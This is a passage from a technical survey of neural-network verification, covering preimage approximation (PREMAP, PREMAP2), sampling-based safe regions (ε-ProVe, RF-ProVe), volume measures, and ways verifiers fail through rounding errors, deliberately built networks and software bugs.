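The last row also depended on a refinement to the bounds. When PREMAP splits on a neuron, fixing the sign of that neuron's input limits the values the other neurons can take. To use this constraint, PREMAP adds a multiple of the neuron's input to the bound, with a sign that keeps the bound valid. It chooses the multiple that gives the largest polytope. Without this term, 733 polytopes covered only 16.5% of the region at 0.09.

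Coverage of 100% means that every safe sample point was in a polytope, which is weaker than a proof that no adversarial example exists. In another MNIST test, with changes of up to 0.04, α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds, while PREMAP reported 100% coverage after 3 seconds. These results aren't directly comparable, because α,β-CROWN was attempting a proof and PREMAP was estimating coverage from samples. With 784 inputs, a region of adversarial examples can be far too small for random samples to hit, but an attacker who follows the gradient may still find it.

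The second kind of domain is a patch, a small rectangle in which every pixel can take any value while the rest of the image stays fixed. It represents a sticker on a sign or glare. The position of the patch mattered more than its size. PREMAP covered 86% of the safe region with 7 polytopes for a 7 × 7 pixel patch in the corner of an MNIST image, but only 43% with 678 polytopes for a 4 × 4 patch in the centre. Zhang and colleagues suggest that central pixels affect the output more and leave more neurons able to switch on or off.

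Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, extended the method to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the whole image and tend to have far more ReLUs. The first layer of their traffic-sign network alone has 28,800. Their version, PREMAP2, changes several parts of the search:

- It chooses neurons mainly by how much error their straight-line bounds cause.
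- It draws new sample points when a part has too few left.
- It uses each split to tighten the bounds on earlier layers as well as later ones.
- It skips the expensive optimization for parts that contain no safe samples.

The experiments comparing PREMAP with PREMAP2 used patches of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels at random positions on traffic signs, with a target of 90% coverage and a limit of ten minutes per image. On the convolutional network, PREMAP reached the target in 36% of cases and PREMAP2 in 70%. On a fully connected network, the share rose from 50% to 85%. When PREMAP2's improvements were switched off one at a time, the new rule for choosing neurons made the most difference and the tighter bounds made little.

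Some of these cases needed no splitting. Among the rest, the share that reached the target rose from 30% to 68% on the convolutional network and from 32% to 79% on the other. The shares grew by factors of about 2.3 and 2.5, somewhat less than the threefold improvement Björklund and colleagues claim in their introduction.

The original PREMAP can still be the better choice when there are few inputs, because it can split on inputs, while PREMAP2 splits on neurons. On the aircraft-steering network, PREMAP2 covered 47% of the region within its ten-minute limit. The original reached 75% in three minutes using input splits for the same range of inputs, although on different hardware.

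In a completed case, the polytopes contain at least 90% of the patches that leave the answer unchanged, counting every combination of colours equally. This does not mean that the sign is safe from stickers, because someone who designs one needs only a single combination that changes the answer. The results are better suited to accidental patches such as graffiti or glare, though these rarely look like random coloured noise.

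### Regions as explanations

PREMAP starts from a domain and looks for safe inputs anywhere in it. Another approach is to start from known inputs and build a region around them. An early example is DeepSafe (Gopinath and colleagues, 2017), which verifies a network within clusters of labelled inputs. Its verified regions lie where data occur, which a large volume alone does not ensure. But the clusters determine the shape of these regions, so the regions may not follow the network's decision boundary.

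More recent work uses such regions to explain a decision. If a network gives the same answer for every input in a region, the conditions that define the region are a sufficient reason for that answer. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) defines a space explanation as a logical formula on the inputs that guarantees a given class. Such a formula is an under-approximation of the safe region, written for a human reader.

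They obtain the formula from a proof. They first fix the input at one sample, and a solver proves that the network can't give it any other class. The proof usually relies on only some facts about the sample, so it also holds for every other input that shares those facts. They extract these facts with Craig interpolation, which takes two statements that contradict each other and finds a third that follows from the first, contradicts the second, and uses only variables that occur in both. Here the first statement fixes the input, the second describes the network giving a different class, and the variables they share are the input features.

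At the point (−1, 0) in the example network, a proof could rely only on x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both being at most 0, which means both neurons are off. The resulting explanation is the entire left wedge, with area 9. The wedge captures a relationship between the two inputs, which a box cannot do because it limits each input separately. The wedge is not always larger than a box, however. The safe box with −3 ≤ x1 < −0.5 and |x2| ≤ 2.5 also contains (−1, 0) and has area 12.5. Neither region contains the other, and Labbaf and colleagues found the same when they compared their explanations with boxes on a network that predicts heart-attack risk from 13 medical features.

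On that network, which has 50 hidden neurons, producing an explanation took one solver call and 0.04 seconds, while building a box took 40 calls and 0.53 seconds. All features could vary in the new explanations, compared with 79% in the boxes. But the new explanations averaged 51 inequalities, compared with about 9 for a box. Removing every unnecessary inequality left about 4, but this took 17 seconds and ran out of time on the larger networks. For MNIST, the explanations had at least 209 inequalities, and one variant of the method averaged 67,000. Explanations of this size are useful as verified regions, but they seem too long for anyone to read as explanations. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, a tutorial on this line of work, discusses the quality of explanations separately.

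*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) uses a simpler kind of explanation, which is a set of features. As long as those features keep their values, the answer is guaranteed to stay the same, even if all the others change by up to ε. In the example, at the origin with ε = 1.5, changing x2 alone keeps f at 0.5 or more, but changing x1 alone can lead to the adversarial example at (1.5, 0). The explanation is therefore "x1 = 0". The verified region is a line segment with no area, so any measure based on volume would rate this explanation as worthless.

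The usual procedure tests features one by one and counts a feature as part of the explanation whenever the verifier times out, so for a large network the explanation can include most of the image. De Palma and colleagues instead sort the features into three groups: those the verifier proves can vary without changing the answer, those for which it finds a change that alters the answer, and those it can't decide. On an MNIST network with about 230,000 ReLUs, the pixels in the second group covered only a small part of the digit and corresponded to a recognisable change in its shape. Only the first group is proven safe, so this method makes explanations easier to read but doesn't enlarge the verified region.

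To show which parts of an image matter, Björklund and colleagues move a 4 × 4 patch across it and estimate what share of all possible patches at each position leaves the network's answer unchanged. They tested this on a network trained to classify a traffic sign in one quarter of an image, with unrelated pictures in the other three. The highlighted patches were always in the quarter with the sign, but for about a fifth of the images no patch changed the answer. Ranking those images' patches by how long PREMAP2 took brought the results close to those of SHAP, a standard explanation method that needs only seconds. However, they estimate the share of harmless patches from random samples rather than the polytopes, so sampling alone could have produced that part of the explanation.

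## Measuring the region, and regions with statistical guarantees

A verified region may be a single ball or a collection of thousands of polytopes, so comparing two of them requires some measure of size. The common measures can give very different impressions. Take the two rectangles from the first section, which lie inside the example network's safe region:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Radius of the largest verified square around the origin | 1 |
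| Volume (here, area) | 16 |
| Coverage ratio (verified volume ÷ safe volume) | 16/20 = 80% |
| Verified share of the domain | 16/36 = 44% |
| Verified share of likely inputs, if each coordinate is normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation 0.5 | 93% |

The radius measures how much error one particular input can tolerate. The coverage ratio measures how well the search did, but it reveals little about the network, because a network that is safe almost nowhere can still have a coverage ratio of 100%. The share of the domain is a better description of the network. At least 44% of this domain is safe, and the true figure is 56%. The last row depends most on assumptions. If the inputs cluster around (2, 0) instead, with the same spread, the same rectangles contain only about 2% of them.

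### Estimating the coverage ratio

The exact volume of the safe region is #P-hard to compute, so researchers run the network on points sampled uniformly from the domain. They estimate the coverage ratio as the fraction of safe samples that lie inside the verified region.

Marzari and colleagues used 10,000 points to compare several methods. In a sample of that size from the example network's domain, about 5,556 points would be safe and 4,444 of those would fall in the rectangles, giving an estimate of 80.0%. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 5,556), or about 0.54 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval from 78.9% to 81.0%. The precision depends on the number of safe points. If only 1% of the domain were safe, the same sample would contain about 100 safe points, and the interval would widen to about 8 percentage points either way.

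Sampling error affects only this percentage, not the proof that the property holds throughout both rectangles. It can affect the proof of a claim such as "at least 90% of this set is safe", because the volume is part of what needs proving. Zhang and colleagues present an algorithm for such claims, but the published version compares an estimated volume with the required share. A result close to the threshold therefore needs an exact volume calculation before it counts as a proof.

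Björklund and colleagues added confidence intervals to PREMAP2 by bootstrapping. The program repeatedly resamples its existing points with replacement and recalculates the volumes, and the spread of the results gives the interval. Both sides of a split must use the same resamples, because a point that leaves one side has to appear on the other. With 2,000 points per part, most of the 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide, probably in part because most patches leave the network's answer unchanged and shares close to 100% are easy to estimate.

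Bootstrapping fails when the sample contains no unsafe points, because every resample is then also entirely safe and the interval shrinks to exactly 100%. But a sample of 2,000 points from a set that is 0.15% unsafe would still contain no unsafe points about one time in twenty.

### Why volume misleads when there are many inputs

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1, so all possible images form a unit cube in 784 dimensions. A cube with half-width 0.07 has a volume of 0.14⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁶⁶⁹, so random points from the unit cube would in practice never land in it.

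Small changes in radius also change the volume enormously. Making the radius 1% larger multiplies the volume by 1.01⁷⁸⁴, or about 2,400, and increasing it from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the volume by about 10⁵².

Suppose the largest safe cube around an image has a half-width, or radius, of 0.07, and a verifier proves safety up to 0.0693. That result is as good as the exact one for nearly any practical purpose, yet the verified cube has only 0.04% of the volume of the largest safe cube. To cover 90% of the volume, the verifier would have to get within 0.013% of the true radius. The coverage ratio can therefore be low even when the result is excellent, and two networks whose safe volumes differ a thousandfold may differ too little in radius for any user to notice. For a ball around an image, radius is a much better measure than volume.

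### Smaller domains, fewer coordinates and weights

One remedy is to measure coverage only within a small domain around one input, as PREMAP does for images. Random points then fall in the region of interest, but the volume is just as sensitive to the radius.

Letting only a few coordinates vary reduces that sensitivity. The colour patches that Björklund and colleagues tested have 27 to 108 free values, so stretching every side of the domain by 1% multiplies its volume by 1.3 for the smallest patch and 2.9 for the largest. The patch can have any shape. To imitate a sunbeam on a stop sign, for example, Björklund and colleagues chose a rough triangle of pixels and allowed those pixels only to become brighter.

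A third option is to give likely inputs more weight. Each sample point x gets a weight w(x), and the estimate sums these weights instead of counting points. For a dark photograph, Björklund and colleagues gave less weight to patches with pixels brighter than the brightest pixel in the image. Such patches are less likely but still possible, for instance if someone attaches a reflector.

The danger is that a handful of points may carry most of the weight. The effective sample size reveals this:

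n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

If all weights are equal, n_eff is n, the full number of points, and if 20 points have equal weight and the rest have none, it is 20. Björklund and colleagues suggest treating an n_eff below 1% of n as a warning that the volume estimates are unreliable. In the example, weighting 10,000 uniform points by the normal distribution in the table gives an effective sample of about 870. With ten inputs of the same kind, ten million points would give an effective sample of only about 50.

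For the dark photograph, n_eff was at least 30% of n. It was only 4% to 7% in a test of whether two small networks predict high incomes equally often for men and women, even after the researchers narrowed each variable's range to raise it. They conclude that the larger network exceeds the permitted gap of 15 percentage points. But their average bounds are 51.1% to 53.2% for women and 66.9% to 68.5% for men, so the gap could be anywhere from 13.7 to 17.4 points and may not exceed 15.

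### ε-ProVe: testing boxes by sampling

So far, sampling has only measured regions that a verifier had already proved safe. Marzari and colleagues go further in their paper on enumerating safe regions and use sampling to decide which regions are safe. Their method, ε-ProVe, starts with the whole domain as one box and works as follows:

1. Draw n random points from the box and run the network on them.
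2. If the property holds at every point, add the box to the safe list.
3. If it fails at every point, add the box to the unsafe list.
4. Otherwise, cut the box in two and test each part, unless the box has reached the minimum side length ε. Boxes that are still mixed at that size stay off both lists.

The guarantee comes from a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1942. If the safe share of a box is less than R, the probability that n random points from the box are all safe is below Rⁿ. With R = 99.5% and n = 1,379, Rⁿ is about 0.1%. The guarantee doesn't require any knowledge of the network's structure.

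With many boxes, the chance that at least one passes by luck is greater. For overall confidence α across m boxes, Marzari and colleagues require

n ≥ ln(1 − α^(1/m)) / ln R.

For 10,000 boxes, 99.9% confidence and R = 99.5%, this gives 3,216 points per box, and the paper uses 3,500. Strictly, m should count every box that the program tests, since each test can be wrong. With 3,500 points per box, the program can run about 41,000 tests. Testing ten times as many boxes takes only about 460 more points per box, but lowering the permitted unsafe share from 0.5% to one in a million takes 6.9 million points even for a single box.

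The theorem also gives a lower bound on coverage. If the domain is scaled to a unit cube with d inputs, and the safe region divides exactly into boxes whose sides are all at least kε long, then the returned boxes contain at least ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ of the safe region's volume, provided that εᵈ is greater than 1 − R. Without the condition on εᵈ, ε-ProVe might discard a mostly unsafe box containing a safe piece that every sample had missed.

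These conditions are very restrictive. With R = 99.5% and two inputs, ε must be above 0.07, so k can be at most 14 and the promised coverage at most 73%. With five inputs, ε must be above 0.34, so k can't reach 3 and the theorem promises nothing. A region with sloping edges, like the hexagon, doesn't divide into finitely many boxes at all. The high coverage in the experiments is therefore a measurement that the theorem does not explain:

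| Network | Inputs | Boxes | Share returned as safe | Reference value | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 335 | 78.5% | 79.1% | 0.4 |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 545 | 64.7% | 67.6% | 61 |
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 2,462 | 97.5% | 99.3% | 27 |

The first reference value comes from an exact count that took almost four hours. The other two come from sampling a million random points, which took less than a second but does not show where the safe inputs are. The choice of cuts greatly affects the number of boxes. ε-ProVe looks for the cut that best separates safe points from unsafe ones. Cutting along a random input instead produced 22,853 boxes on the same ACAS Xu network.

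Marzari and colleagues also ran an exact method on all 252 boxes returned for another two-input network. Only two contained unsafe inputs, which made up less than 0.05% of each, about a tenth of the guarantee's limit.

For one of the ACAS Xu networks, the property fails on about 0.15% of its domain. Because this is below the guarantee's 0.5% limit, ε-ProVe could have returned the entire domain as safe without breaking the guarantee. The chance of that was about 1 in 190. In the actual run, the program found failures and cut the domain into smaller boxes.

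### RF-ProVe: fewer boxes from many trees

ε-ProVe can return thousands of boxes because every cut divides the domain further. In their paper on learning preimage bounds, Marzari and colleagues address this with RF-ProVe, which borrows from random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. A decision tree repeatedly divides the data according to whether one input is above or below some value, so each of its end points, or leaves, corresponds to a box.

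RF-ProVe labels 20,000 random points as safe or unsafe, then trains many decision trees, each at most five cuts deep, on random resamples of them. It collects the leaves that contain only safe points. A leaf with few training points may look safe by chance, so RF-ProVe tests it on n = ln δ / ln R new points and discards it if any of them is unsafe. For an error probability δ of 0.1% and R = 99.5%, n is again 1,379. RF-ProVe stops once the estimated coverage reaches its target.

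Without the new points, 3.5% of the returned volume was unsafe on a spacecraft-landing task and 3.4% on the aircraft-steering task. With them, the figure was 0.3% for both. The comparison with earlier methods used the same control networks as PREMAP:

| Task | Method | Pieces | Coverage | Unsafe share | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0 | 32 |
| | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 |
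| | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 |
| Spacecraft landing | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0 | 85 |
| | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 |
| | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 |
| Aircraft steering | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0 | 656 |
| | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 |
| | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

On the first two tasks, RF-ProVe was slower than ε-ProVe, and its main advantage was that it produced fewer boxes. Part of that advantage comes from allowing boxes to overlap, which the other two methods do not. On aircraft steering, RF-ProVe was the only method to reach the 90% target.

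The guarantee is weaker than the paper suggests. The 0.1% error probability applies to each box separately. The largest forest that Marzari and colleagues consider could produce 32,000 candidate boxes, and 99.9% confidence in all the boxes together would take about 3,450 points per box. The program also skips the new test if a leaf already contains enough safe training points. Those points are not an independent test, because the tree placed its cuts to exclude the unsafe points in the same sample.

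Overlap causes another problem. Four boxes can each be 99.5% safe while their union is only 98% safe. This happens when all four contain the same safe rectangle and each extends past a different side of it into unsafe inputs, so they share the safe part but not the unsafe strips. The proof doesn't account for this because it treats the volume of the union as the sum of the boxes' volumes, even when the boxes overlap.

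The coverage theorem requires far more training data than the experiments used. At a depth of five cuts, it requires more than 1.4 million points for two inputs and over a billion for four. The results above are still good evidence that the method works on these tasks, but a user should measure the coverage and the unsafe share on each new network.

### Attackers and random disturbances

A returned box may contain unsafe inputs, and an attacker can search for them even if they are too rare for random sampling to find.

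Suppose each of 784 pixels can change by up to ε in either direction, and f is 392ε minus the sum of the changes. The property fails if every pixel increases by ε/2, half the permitted amount. Random changes mostly cancel, so their sum typically stays within about 16ε of zero, and the probability that it reaches 392ε is less than 1 in 10⁴². ε-ProVe would return the whole cube of permitted changes as safe, and its statistical guarantee would be correct, even though an attacker who follows the gradient would find a failure in one step.

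The usual reply is that random disturbances, unlike attacks, are not aimed at the unsafe part. Zhao (2025) argues in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* that the worst case matters for security, but that ordinary operation only requires keeping the probability of failure below an acceptable threshold. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) similarly argues that training a network for the worst case tends to be overly conservative.

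This reply holds for sensor noise only if the random points resemble the real disturbances. ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe sample each box uniformly. If real inputs are up to ten times as dense in some parts of the box as uniform sampling assumes, an unsafe share of 0.5% by volume could be as much as 5% of the inputs. Wilks's result holds for any distribution, so one can draw the points from realistic data. When the distribution is unknown, a cautious estimate has to allow for unfavourable ones, as *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) aims to do.

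The acceptable threshold also depends on how often the system acts. At a failure rate of 0.5%, a controller that makes ten decisions per second would make a wrong one every 20 seconds on average. Zhao points out that safety depends on the whole system, including backups and human supervision, so a wrong decision need not cause an accident. Even so, 0.5% seems far too high for most safety-critical uses. The failure rate matters less when the regions only guide training, as in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, which describes a way to train safety certificates for controllers.

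Zhao describes methods that estimate the probability of much rarer failures. One of them, adaptive multilevel splitting, keeps the sample points where f is lowest, generates new points near them and repeats this until it reaches failures. If each round keeps the lowest tenth, six rounds reach events with a probability of one in a million. The result is still an estimate, and the search can miss an isolated region of failures.

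When a network has few inputs, a proof can take the input distribution into account. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for normally distributed inputs. It divides the input space into boxes and uses linear bounds to prove that some are entirely safe and others entirely unsafe. A standard formula gives the exact probability of an input falling in each box. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability that the property holds, and 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper bound.

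In the example, the two verified rectangles give a lower bound of 93.4% for the distribution in the first table. The property fails wherever x1 ≥ 1, which gives an upper bound of 97.7%. The true value is about 97.5%.

To narrow the interval, Li and colleagues always divide the undecided box with the highest probability. They choose where to cut it using sample points near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. On benchmarks that included ACAS Xu and a rocket-landing controller, their method was up to ten times faster than basic branch and bound. The samples affect only where the boxes are cut, so an unlucky sample slows the method down but doesn't make its bounds wrong.

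## Checking that a verified region is really safe

A region with a statistical guarantee may contain a few unsafe inputs, but a region with a proof should contain none. If someone finds an adversarial example in a region with a proof, the solver may have missed the nearest adversarial example, rounding errors may have made the calculation wrong, the network in use may differ from the verified one, or the verifier may have a bug. These faults need different checks. Checking the proof won't help if the user chose the wrong property to verify.

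### A local optimum taken for the nearest failure

A local solver may stop at an adversarial example that is not the nearest one, so it gives only an upper bound on the safe radius. In the example network with centre (−1, 0), stopping at (0.5, 1.5) instead of (1, 0) gives a Euclidean radius of 2.12 instead of 2. The unsafe part of the ball of radius 2.12 lies to the right of x1 = 1 and makes up about 0.8% of the ball, so 100 random test points would all miss it 44% of the time. A complete verifier would find it when checking the whole ball, and a local search that started near (1, 0) would probably find it too.

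Chehade and colleagues state that the answer from LEVIS's fast solver is globally optimal provided the neurons' on/off states match those at the solution. At (0.5, 1.5), only the ReLU on x1 + x2 is on, and this point is the nearest failure among inputs with that pattern. But both ReLUs are on at (1, 0). A user would already have to know the true nearest failure to confirm that the patterns match, so the condition is of little use as a check.

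The solver also loosens each ReLU slightly. The complementarity constraint requires the ReLU's output times the gap between its output and input to be 0, but the solver allows a product of up to about 0.00001. The output can then be too high by 0.00001 when the input is 1, and by √0.00001, or about 0.003, when the input is 0. This error is fairly harmless, because loosening the constraint can only bring the nearest apparent failure closer. In the example, it moves that failure from x1 = 1 to x1 = 0.99999, which makes the ball slightly too small. Running the real network at that point shows the error, since f is still 0.00002.

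Chehade and colleagues report that the solver's error in global optimality stayed within 0.004 in their experiments. This result doesn't bound the error for new inputs, and in the example the error is 0.12. Even an error of 0.004 could matter, since if it is an absolute distance, it is 4% of the 0.1 radius around the MNIST "7". Subtracting 0.004 from each radius is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't prove that the smaller ball is safe.

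### Tolerances inside the solver

A full MIP searches globally, but its solver rounds numbers and accepts small violations of the constraints. Suppose it treats a = 0.00001 as 0. The constraint y ≤ u·a should then force the output of an inactive ReLU to 0, but if u is 10,000, it allows an output of 0.1. Tight neuron bounds keep u small, which limits this error. Such slack usually makes the radius too small, which is safe, but a rounding error is dangerous if it makes the solver discard a part of the search that contains a failure.

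In 2021, Zombori and colleagues designed a network to cause such errors in a verifier's optimization solver, and showed how to insert hidden behaviour into an existing network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity included this attack in a comparison in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). It fooled MIPVerify, the MIP-based verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, and two other verifiers that use optimization, but not DeepPoly or DeepZ, which only propagate bounds through the network.

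### Rounding errors in an ordinary network

Networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, whereas 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. The order of operations also matters, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both. A verifier that assumes exact real arithmetic can therefore prove a property that fails when the network runs.

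Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this can happen without any tampering with the network. They trained small image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and used MIPVerify to check them. For each of 32 images per dataset that the verifier had proved safe, they proceeded as follows:

1. They darkened the image until the verifier could only just prove it safe. Darkening it by a further ten-millionth would have lost the proof.
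2. They used the verifier to find the point in the permitted set where the correct class had the smallest lead.
3. They added random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel to small patches and kept those that reduced the lead, until rounding errors changed the answer.

They tried this on five ways of computing the same network in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Of the 320 combinations of image and implementation, 82 produced an adversarial example inside a set that the verifier had declared safe. A fast convolution method with larger rounding errors produced 32 of these in 64 attempts. Many attempts failed because the verifier timed out, so 82 out of 320 probably understates the problem for images this close to the limit.

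For most images, the smallest value of f is not that close to 0, so Jia and Rinard had to darken the images to create a borderline case. But a search for the largest safe ball always produces a borderline case, because it ends exactly where the smallest value of f reaches 0, so no one should use a maximal ball at its full computed radius.

Loose bounds give a verifier some accidental protection against rounding errors. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images safe but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard could still fool it by designing the network themselves. They set up one neuron whose input, in exact arithmetic, could reach 0 but never exceed it. They then made the classification depend on whether that neuron's output was above one ten-millionth. Rounding errors pushed the output over that threshold in all five implementations.

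### When the deployed network is a different one

Szász and colleagues made a network's behaviour depend on the machine that runs it. They added detector neurons to an MNIST classifier trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. One detector computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ to distinguish 32-bit from 64-bit arithmetic. Others detect the order in which the machine adds numbers. When a detector fires, the network gives wrong answers.

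Accuracy was 98.11% in the harmless setting and 0.11% in the other. One of the networks had 0.11% accuracy when a graphics processor ran the images one at a time and 98.11% when it ran them in batches of ten, because the batch size changed the order of the additions.

They then tested ten set-ups of eight verifiers on 100 images. Every set-up missed the precision detector and the hardest of the three order detectors. Six missed the middle one, and all ten caught the easiest. The hardest detector did not fire in any of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried, so the danger for that network was only potential.

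These networks are built with malicious intent, so a user who trains a network in-house faces less risk. An ordinary network has no neurons designed to magnify a rounding error, so different machines should compute nearly the same f. A user cannot safely assume this about a network from an untrusted source.

Quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer digits to save memory and time, can cause larger differences. If it changes the constant 2 in the example network to 1.98, the right-hand edge of the safe region moves from x1 = 1 to x1 = 0.99. A square of half-width 0.995 around the origin, correctly verified for the original network, then contains failures, so the quantized network needs its own verification. A quantized network can also be easier to verify faithfully. Jia and Rinard point out that if all weights and activations are multiples of fixed steps, the exact sums are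 also multiples of a known step. If that step is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding each computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value.

Converting the network to the verifier's file format can also introduce errors. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes exporters that record only the operations from one particular run and so miss other branches of the program. Differences in image preprocessing, or in how a layer pads the edges of an image, can also make the converted network behave differently from the original. The proof then holds for the converted network but may not hold for the one in use. Comparing the outputs of both versions on many inputs catches most of these mistakes.

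### Bugs in the verifier

Verifiers are large programs, and their bugs are hard to notice because a false proof looks correct unless another tool finds a counterexample. In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, reported that every property in a set of vision-transformer queries held. Researchers later traced these results to a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

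In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built a test in which any proof of safety is false, because every case contains a planted point that the network misclassifies. They trained 26 small networks on random data to misclassify these points by a small margin and to resist attacks everywhere else. The planted points were close to the corners of the permitted cube, with every coordinate changed by at least 98% of the limit. The team then ran strong attacks, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and kept only the 206 cases in which the attacks found no misclassified point.

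Three of the tools they tested failed:

| Verifier | Where it failed | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | two networks with average pooling | 10 of 10 when splitting on neurons, 7 of 10 when splitting on inputs |
| NeuralSAT | the same two networks | 10 of 10 when splitting on neurons, 4 of 10 when splitting on inputs |
| Marabou, 2023 version | one network with a smooth activation function and two vision transformers | 29 of 30 |
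| Marabou, 2024 version | none found | 0 |
| PyRAT | none found | 0 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because they use the same software library to compute bounds. For average pooling, which replaces small blocks of values with their mean, the library assumed that neighbouring blocks never overlap. Its developers have since fixed this. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown. The clean results for PyRAT and the newer Marabou are weaker evidence than they look, since neither could run the vision transformers and both left many cases undecided.

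The competition has since adopted the test. Kaulen and colleagues describe the 2025 version, in which every property fails, so a tool that reports a proof probably has a bug. In the 2026 version, α,β-CROWN received one penalty on 60 queries and NeuralSAT received eight. Over the whole main track, Ladner and colleagues list penalties for eight of the 13 tools, from one each for α,β-CROWN and CORA to 955 for Agate, an unfinished prototype. Vibecheck and PyRAT, which came second and third, had none. Tools are also penalized for reporting a violation without a valid counterexample, so the penalty count overstates the number of false proofs.

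### Margins and a second verifier

The easiest remedy is to shrink the region a little. In SoundnessBench, shrinking every cube by 3% would have excluded all the planted points, although the bug would have remained. But shrinking alone is not reliable, because if f stays barely above 0 over a long distance, the smaller ball is still a borderline case. Jia and Rinard warn against claiming safety at a radius of 0.09999 just because a floating-point verifier has accepted 0.1.

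It helps to require a margin in the output as well, by proving f > δ instead of f > 0. The margin δ should exceed any difference in f between the verified and the deployed network. In the example, δ = 0.01 reduces the safe radius around the origin only from 1 to 0.995, but the reduction is larger where f is flatter. No standard value of δ is safe for an untrusted network, because its designer can multiply all the scores by ten million, which magnifies the rounding errors too.

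The next step is to give the smaller region to a second, complete verifier that shares as little code as possible with the first, so α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT make a poor pair. Checking a cube is a standard query. A Euclidean ball is harder, because a box around it may include unsafe corners. When the network has few inputs, a polytope that encloses the ball works better. For instance, a regular octagon that encloses the circle of radius 1.9 around (−1, 0) lies entirely inside the example's safe region, while the smallest enclosing square does not. The competition's newer file format can express sloping boundaries like the octagon's.

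An attack should come before a second proof because it is quicker. It can show that a region is unsafe, but failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove the region safe, as the 206 hidden counterexamples show. The attack should use the deployed implementation, since a failure may occur only there. The user also has to decide what counts as a failure near the boundary. The 2026 competition required a counterexample to lie exactly inside the permitted set. If its output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the result could not overturn another tool's proof. A cautious user would treat such a near miss as a reason to shrink the region.

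### Rounding outward

A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 then becomes the interval from 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 2, and subtracting 2²⁴ gives the interval from 0 to 2. This interval contains both the exact answer, 1, and the answer a 32-bit machine computes, 0.

Outward rounding works if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order as the deployed network. The hardest detector by Szász and colleagues adds 512 ones, then adds a huge number, then subtracts it. If the huge number is 2²⁴, every step in that order is exact, so outward rounding gives exactly 512. If the deployed network starts with 2²⁴ instead, it loses each 1 to rounding and ends up with 0, which is outside the verifier's bounds.

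Szász and colleagues prove that bounds computed with one order of operations can fail to contain the result computed in another order. They also prove that the bounds are valid when the deployed network uses a fixed order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. A single-threaded controller on a known chip may meet this condition, but a graphics processor that schedules additions unpredictably does not. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the deployed network would still round.

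### Proofs that a small program can check

A user can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim of safety usually comes with no such easy check, so the user has to trust the whole verifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes having the verifier write out a proof that a much simpler program checks, so that only the simpler program has to be correct.

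The proof is a tree of cases. At the end of each branch, the verifier supplies multipliers that combine the linear constraints into an obvious contradiction. Take the example network on the square of half-width 0.9 around the origin, and suppose that it contains a failure, so that f ≤ 0 somewhere:

- If both ReLUs are on, then 2 − 2·x1 ≤ 0. Half of this plus x1 − 0.9 ≤ 0 gives 0.1 ≤ 0.
- If only the ReLU on x1 + x2 is on, then 2 − x1 − x2 ≤ 0. Adding x1 − 0.9 ≤ 0 and x2 − 0.9 ≤ 0 gives 0.2 ≤ 0.
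- If only the ReLU on x1 − x2 is on, then 2 − x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Adding x1 − 0.9 ≤ 0 and −x2 − 0.9 ≤ 0 gives 0.2 ≤ 0.
- If both are off, then 2 ≤ 0.

The checker confirms that the four cases cover everything and that the sums are right. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

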